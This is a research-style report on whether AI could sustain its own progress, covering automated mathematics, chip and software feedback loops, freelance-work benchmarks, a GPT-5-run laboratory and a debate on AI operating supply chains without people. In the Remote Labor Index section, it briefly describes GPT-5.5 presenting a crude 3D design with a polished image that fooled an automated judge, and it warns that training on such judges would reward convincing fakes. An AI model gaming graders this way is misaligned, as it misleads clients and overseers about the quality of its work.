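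Libraries of checked mathematics are another way to pass on gains. Anthropic had Claude translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took 11 days. Its agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them. Buzzard, quoted in TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*, thinks such output is now robust enough to build on. The start-up Axiom Math has done the same for the Stacks Project, a reference work of more than 7,600 pages on algebraic geometry, according to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*.

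So far there is little sign that AI builds on this stock. Alpöge's library depends directly only on Mathlib, so anything else it needed was either proved again or copied in. Checked proofs also need upkeep, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. *Studying proof data with proof theory* moved several collections to a common version, and 67% of the solutions to Olympiad problems and 20% of the theorems on sphere packing stopped working. In a large project written by people, the loss was under 5%. Longer proofs broke more often, which is a bad sign for libraries of 17 million lines.

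### Good problems and new theory

The loop would also need a supply of problems worth solving, and AI may already write some of its own. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed certain questions in the October release. They doubt that anyone at OpenAI had thought of these questions, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this.

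Producing open questions is easy, however, and a proof checker can't rank them. Buzzard read thirty of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant. Another reader might choose differently, and nobody can turn that judgement into a reward as clear-cut as Lean's. Bailey and colleagues had the same difficulty on a small scale with their problem-writer.

Theory is even harder to reward because its value may take years to show. It consists of definitions and methods that make many problems easier at once. In a July lecture, Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, distinguished solving open problems from building theory. He also warned of "proof indigestion", a flood of results that may be true without being useful. Marcus wrote in *Two critical updates re: Astra and mathematics* that he had seen no evidence that AI could build theory.

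That was before the Riemann proof, the best candidate for a counterexample. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Alpöge's method already extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, which suggests that it is more than a trick for one problem. But James Maynard of Oxford observed in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) that no person fully understands the proof yet. He was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but found it slightly unsatisfying that AI had done so much of it.

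Other mathematicians disagree more sharply about the October release. Infobae quotes Michael Douglas of Harvard, who thinks it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University, who called some of its manuscripts AI slop. The Association for Human Mathematics rejects the claim that the release advances the subject at all and wants mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, according to *Mathematicians did not ask for this* in The Indian Express. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit makes the argument underlying these objections, which is that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, but solutions are a stand-in for new understanding, and a company can collect them without adding much understanding.

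This is a strong objection if the goal of mathematics is human understanding. It is a weaker objection to the possibility of a self-sustaining loop, because an AI system could reuse a method that no person has understood. To do so, the system would have to recognise which few hundred of its 17 million lines contain the method, and nobody has shown that any system can do this reliably.

### From mathematics back to AI

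Training on long proofs may teach a model to break up a problem, notice its own mistakes and abandon a failing approach, all of which help in AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including part of the work of making better AI. Understanding AI says this is possible, but that the skill may not extend far beyond mathematics and code.

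There is some evidence of transfer between neighbouring fields: in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, practice on coding tasks alone improved a model's mathematics. No published study has measured the transfer that matters here, which is whether practice on proofs makes a model better at AI research. The 2026 results don't show this either, because general improvement seems to have led to better mathematics rather than the reverse. OpenAI describes a general model that had improved across its benchmarks and then turned out to be extraordinary at mathematics. It does not report that the proofs made a later model better.

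A laboratory could measure the effect by training two copies of a model with equal compute, one on proofs and the other on a mixture of other checkable tasks, and then comparing them on AI research problems that neither had seen. A clear lead for the copy trained on proofs would be the first direct evidence for this route.

Proofs could also give models a better reward for programming, because a program that only stores the expected test answers cannot be proved to work on every input. Axiom Math hopes its library will help agents write verified software. Someone still has to state exactly what a program should do, which is often the hard part of writing software.

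The other route is through theorems about algorithms. Training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps to multiply two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns. One of the October results lowers the best known exponent from about 2.37 to 2.25, a huge advance by the field's standards.

The new method has not yet made any computation faster. Theorems of this kind leave out a constant factor, which can be enormous. If the method takes *c* × *n*<sup>2.25</sup> steps for a table with *n* rows, it takes fewer steps than the schoolbook method only when *n* is larger than *c*<sup>4/3</sup>. If *c* is 1,000, the table must have more than 10,000 rows, a size that large models do use. If *c* is a million, it must have more than 100 million rows, far more than any table in a present model.

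Even a usable version would bring only a limited gain, and another such gain would require another theorem. Suppose it cut the cost of matrix multiplication by 10%, and that matrix multiplication accounts for 80% of the cost of training. Training would then cost 8% less. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, that adds about half a point to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Other results are further from use. In October OpenAI's model also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain problems must be. The disproof allows for faster algorithms but does not necessarily provide a practical one. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, in the same month's release, shows that good approximate solutions to some problems cannot be found efficiently. It can save researchers a fruitless search but cannot speed up a program. By contrast,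 AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by testing many versions of a program, without any new theorem.

Training is therefore the more promising route, though no one has measured its effect. The effect of theorems is easier to trace, and so far it is close to zero. AI developers usually learn whether a method works by running it, and proving theorems faster does not shorten those runs.

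## Experimental science, chip production and the wider economy

Most work in science, industry and offices can't be checked automatically, and much of it depends on experiments or machinery that nobody can speed up. If AI began to drive its own progress in software and AI research, the effect on other fields would depend on how far its new skills carried over to them.

### Narrow and broad capability

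Cunningham and colleagues divide AI capability into two kinds: narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, and broad capability, which is skill at work that raises economic output. Better algorithms improve both, but in their model only narrow capability contributes to the feedback loop. AI's skill at building AI could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while its skill at running a hospital improved at an ordinary pace. The division is a simplification, because a narrow acceleration would probably extend to other easily checked work, such as much of mathematics.

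For broad capability to accelerate too, the model needs an extra condition. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, broad capability rises by some percentage, which may shrink as the algorithms improve. It must not shrink so fast that it cancels the acceleration in the algorithms themselves. In symbols,

*E* + *s* > 1.

Here *E* is the total feedback on algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency accelerates on its own only if *E* exceeds one. The term *s*, which Cunningham and colleagues call a superelasticity, measures how the benefit to broad capability changes as efficiency grows. It is negative if the benefit shrinks.

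If *E* is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency raises its growth rate by about 15%, so after five doublings efficiency grows twice as fast as at the start.

| Loss of benefit per doubling of efficiency | *E* + *s* | Growth rate of broad capability after five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 2.0 times the original |
| 10% | 1.05 | 1.2 times the original |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.7 times the original |

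In the last row, AI improves its own algorithms twice as fast as before, while its progress at everything else has slowed by a third.

Cunningham and colleagues guess that *s* is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen at a nearly constant rate with each tenfold increase in training computation. But the index mostly covers work that is easy to score, so it is weak evidence about the fields where a lag is most likely. Cunningham and colleagues still think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

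### Why the gains might spread, and why they might not

The main argument that gains in AI research would spread to other fields comes from Cotra, who writes in Planned Obsolescence that she expects AI built by automated researchers to need far less data to learn new skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe how this might happen. A narrow system optimized only for benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from few examples, or one that keeps learning while in use.

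Skills can also transfer directly. For example, practice on coding tasks improved a model's mathematics. AI companies use their revenue to buy chips, which improve their models at many kinds of work.

The first argument against spread is that some fields depend on slow experiments. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but with smaller gains in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development and high-energy physics, than in fields where reasoning or simulation is enough. For example, if a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test in patients, AI that designed it instantly would only cut the total from ten years to eight.

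A lack of training data is another obstacle. The internet is full of code, but hardly anyone writes down how to get an unreliable machine working again, because technicians learn this from each other on the job. Many fields also lack a quick, inexpensive way to check results, so a model cannot practise millions of times and learn which attempts were good.

An algorithm that learned from few examples would help with scarce data and tacit knowledge, and it would need fewer expensive checks of its outputs. But it would not shorten clinical trials, so slow experiments are the obstacle most likely to remain.

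### A test on freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete paid freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

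In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% within eight months. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a 41.3% success rate for the model the company released in November 2026. Part of the rise comes from better test conditions, as the Center for AI Safety gave later agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised each draft.

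Anthropic's results also allow a comparison with coding. The table shows how much the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grew from one model to the next. Odds are a fairer measure than percentage points when starting scores differ between tests.

| Test | Kind of work | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work, scored with a rubric | 61.5% | 66.1% | 1.2 times |
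| FrontierSWE | Coding | 56.3% | 69.9% | 1.8 times |
| FrontierCode | Coding | 32.4% | 49.1% | 2.0 times |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research on a computer | 52.6% | 74.6% | 2.6 times |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 times |
| RoboDojo Sim | Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 times |

The freelance score grew faster than either coding score, which is evidence against a large lag in broad capability. But this evidence covers only a single step between two models, and the score on the other test of office work barely changed. The newer model still fails on most freelance projects.

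These gains came without a cheap and reliable verifier. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. But it passed far too many projects from newer models, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, when people accepted only 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom and produced a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to see that the design is crude. If a developer used such a judge as a training reward, the AI model would learn to make convincing fakes.

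Models can therefore improve at work that machines cannot yet grade well. The scores do not show whether the improvement came from transfer or from examples that companies paid people to produce and grade. Such examples would make AI more useful, but progress that depended on them would require a growing supply of human work.

METR's time horizon is little help in forecasting how well AI will do this kind of work, because on the freelance projects, models are no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they cannot do some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music.

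The index by Mazeika and colleagues excludes physical work, projects that involve dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to appear, so it cannot test the objection about slow experiments.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Automated laboratories provide a more direct test of that objection. In one of the best-documented cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe each round of the loop:

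1. GPT-5 designs a batch of plates. Each plate holds 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program rejects designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots combine the ingredients and usually leave the reactions to run for 20 hours.
4. An instrument measures how brightly each mixture glows, which shows how much of a fluorescent protein it has made.
5. GPT-5 analyses the results and designs the next batch.

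Six rounds took six months, and the last three took two months, or about 20 days each. The 20-hour reaction took up only about 4% of each of these later rounds. If everything else took no time, the laboratory could run 24 times as many rounds. More intelligence could speed it up further only by changing the reaction or the way of measuring it.

Other experiments have much shorter cycles. A laboratory called PoLARIS, which tunes the brightness of lead-free nanomaterials, ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*. It runs reactions in tiny flowing droplets and measures the products automatically. Cycle times vary too much for a single forecast to cover all of experimental science.

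The protein project cut the cost from $698 to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record. It is unclear how much GPT-5 contributed to this. The largest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The team also switched to better DNA and cell extract at about the same time. Buntz (2026) reports in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* that Michael Jewett, whose group held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of that group's key substitutions, a cheaper form of the building blocks for RNA, before it saw the paper.

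People chose the problem, wrote the robots' protocols, bought new ingredients, and prepared and loaded the materials. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of the recipes on twelve other proteins, the recipe produced six of them in amounts large enough to see on a standard test.

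The project is good evidence that AI can run the middle of an experimental cycle, but it is not a self-improvement loop, because cheaper protein does not help anyone train a better language model. Checking also remains expensive. Smith and colleagues found that most of the cost of such laboratories is ingredients and disposable equipment, not staff. Better AI can reduce the number of wasted experiments, but each experiment still uses up materials.

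### Software, chip technology and chip production

Some physical work feeds back into AI, especially chipmaking. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways to make them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machinery that supply them.

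| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Many months to equip factories and make the new chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

These probabilities assume that AI has fully automated the work in each loop and that regulation or conflict does not intervene. Forethought calls all these numbers very rough, but in its estimates the fastest loop is the least likely to sustain itself.

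This is because returns differ. In software, Forethought's central estimate is that doubling research effort yields 1.2 doublings of progress, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so the return could easily be less than one. In chip technology, each past doubling of research inputs came with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Part of that gain came from more equipment and materials instead of more thought, and progress will slow near physical limits, but five is well above one. In chip production, twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots' design would push the return above one, unless raw materials became much harder to extract.

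Forethought expects AI to automate software work first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip research would come next, because it is more varied, much of the expertise passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and the experiments happen in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robotics.

The loops add to one another, so hardware could drive further progress after software slows down. Forethought estimates a 75% chance that progress would accelerate with software and chip technology combined, and a 90% chance with all three loops. In one of its scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and progress picks up again when AI and robots expand the supply of chips. A slowdown after a burst of software progress would therefore not prove that self-improvement had ended.

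### When revenue closes the loop

A company can benefit from a hardware loop without owning robots or chip factories, because it can buy chips with its revenue. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these purchases could add. If one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 9% more productive, the software loop has a strength of about 0.59 and needs another 0.41 to sustain itself.

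Suppose each extra index point also raises revenue by *v*, and the company's purchases of training chips rise in proportion. This adds 6.5 × *v* to the loop, because capability responds to training computation with a strength of 6.5 in the calibration. *v* must be at least 6% to supply the missing 0.41. If one index point makes research only 3% more productive, the lower figure given earlier, *v* must be about 12%.

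AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If better models caused all of that growth, and capability rose by 15 points a year, each point would add about 7% to revenue. That is enough to close the loop in the first case but not in the second. The 7% is probably too high, since some of the growth comes from customers who are only now adopting AI that already existed. However, the calculation leaves out chips for experiments and for running AI researchers, and including them would lower the revenue gain needed. Software and revenue together may therefore be close to sustaining acceleration, though neither would be enough alone.

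This loop is slower and more fragile than the calculation suggests. Investors rather than customers provide most of the money AI companies spend, and they could withdraw it long before the technology reached a limit. Making and running chips also requires factories, power and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

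Feedback through the whole economy looks much weaker for now. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. AI companies can still grow quickly by taking a larger share of other companies' spending, but that share cannot grow forever.

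### The debate over an AI supply chain without people

To keep expanding its own hardware, AI needs working mines, factories and power plants. In an interview with Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debated whether AI could run these without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

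Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra believes the main problem is the software that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars, and that AI could soon make much better use of existing robot bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Recent evidence supports Cotra on the software, since Anthropic's score on simulated robotics more than doubled from one model to the next. But simulations don't test how motors wear or how well real robot hands work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that robots still struggle in unstructured surroundings, although self-driving cars have reached mass deployment.

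Durability is Lee's better argument. A human body can work for decades and heals itself, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is useless in most jobs. Lee described sidewalk delivery robots that had seemed, six years earlier, about to spread everywhere. The technology worked, but repairs, human support and thin profit margins apparently slowed the business's growth.

Cotra replied that if good robots existed and output doubled every year, forecasters should extend the trend, as they do for solar panels. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year for ten years, they would make about 20 million in total. That could be enough for Cotra, who pictures an AI population that needs millions of bodies, but Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion. Even with a steady trend and durable robots, the date depends on how large an economy the AI needs.

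Lee and Cotra disagree about whether people will still be needed for the last few percent of the work. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs, while people carry parts, fix breakdowns and crawl into awkward spaces. These tasks are scattered around the world and have to be done on site, at a mine in Chile for example, so he doubts that a few thousand people could keep the system running. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these remaining tasks too, much as language models learned many kinds of mental work at once. The Boston laboratory is currently closer to what Lee describes, with robots running the experiments and people preparing and loading the materials.

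Lee also asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that aren't in any book. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on this knowledge while the specialists are still there, because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. Her first answer is strong for chip factories but weaker for obscure suppliers, where the incentive is smaller. The second depends on how much damage each mistake does, since trial and error works much better when a failed attempt ruins one silicon wafer than when it stops a factory for a month.

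Lee wasn't sure that the incentive was strong even in chip factories. Replacing the staff would save wages, but it might not make a factory produce chips faster. Cotra answered that the main benefit would be more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make. Clara Collier, the interviewer, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers makes new factories hard to staff. Lee agreed that building more factories would be very profitable, but he suspected that the shortage is of expertise rather than routine labour.

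Cotra also thinks a superintelligent AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks such machines might take decades to develop. Nobody has evidence that would settle this disagreement, which explains some of the difference between their forecasts.

Lee has the stronger case about complete independence from people, which requires every obscure task to go right. But the feedback loops require only a large reduction in the number of people needed, and Cotra's case is stronger there. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes tens of millions of people. Both would watch the quality of robot hands and the number, cost and durability of humanoid robots to see whose forecast is on track.

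### Which fields could sustain their own progress first

The ordering below is an inference from the evidence in this report, not a published result. It ranks fields by how soon AI's work in them could help sustain faster AI progress. A field ranks higher if checking a result takes few resources, each cycle is short, and the result directly improves AI or increases its supply.

| Rank | Field | Cost of checking | Time per cycle | Feedback into AI |
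|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software for training and running AI | Low | Minutes to days | Direct, but each gain is often small |
| 2 | AI research | Moderate to high | Hours for small experiments, months for full training runs | Direct and potentially large |
| 3 | Chip technology | Low in simulation, high in a factory | Days to many months | Direct, after a delay |
| 4 | Chip production | High | Years | Direct and large, but late |
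| 5 | Mathematics | Low with a proof checker | Hours to days | Weak so far |
| 6 | Automated laboratory science | Moderate to high | Minutes to weeks | Mostly indirect |
| 7 | Drug trials and most services | High | Months to years | Almost entirely through revenue |

Mathematical results are among the easiest to check, but mathematics ranks below chip production because a new chip factory adds computing power, while few theorems affect the next AI model. General AI progress may still speed up mathematical discovery many years before chip production speeds up.

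The first two fields, software and AI research, form one loop, since faster training code reduces the compute that experiments need and better research leads to new code to improve. Software comes first because its results are available sooner, but AI research matters more for whether the loop lasts. Chip technology and laboratory science also overlap. A fast automated laboratory that worked on chip materials would rank much higher than one that worked on proteins.

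The position of chip technology is the least certain. If simulations could reliably predict how a new chip would perform and how many working copies a factory would get from each wafer, AI could try thousands of designs for the price of making one, and the field might advance about as fast as AI research. But if most gains still required new factory equipment, it would move at nearly the pace of chip production.
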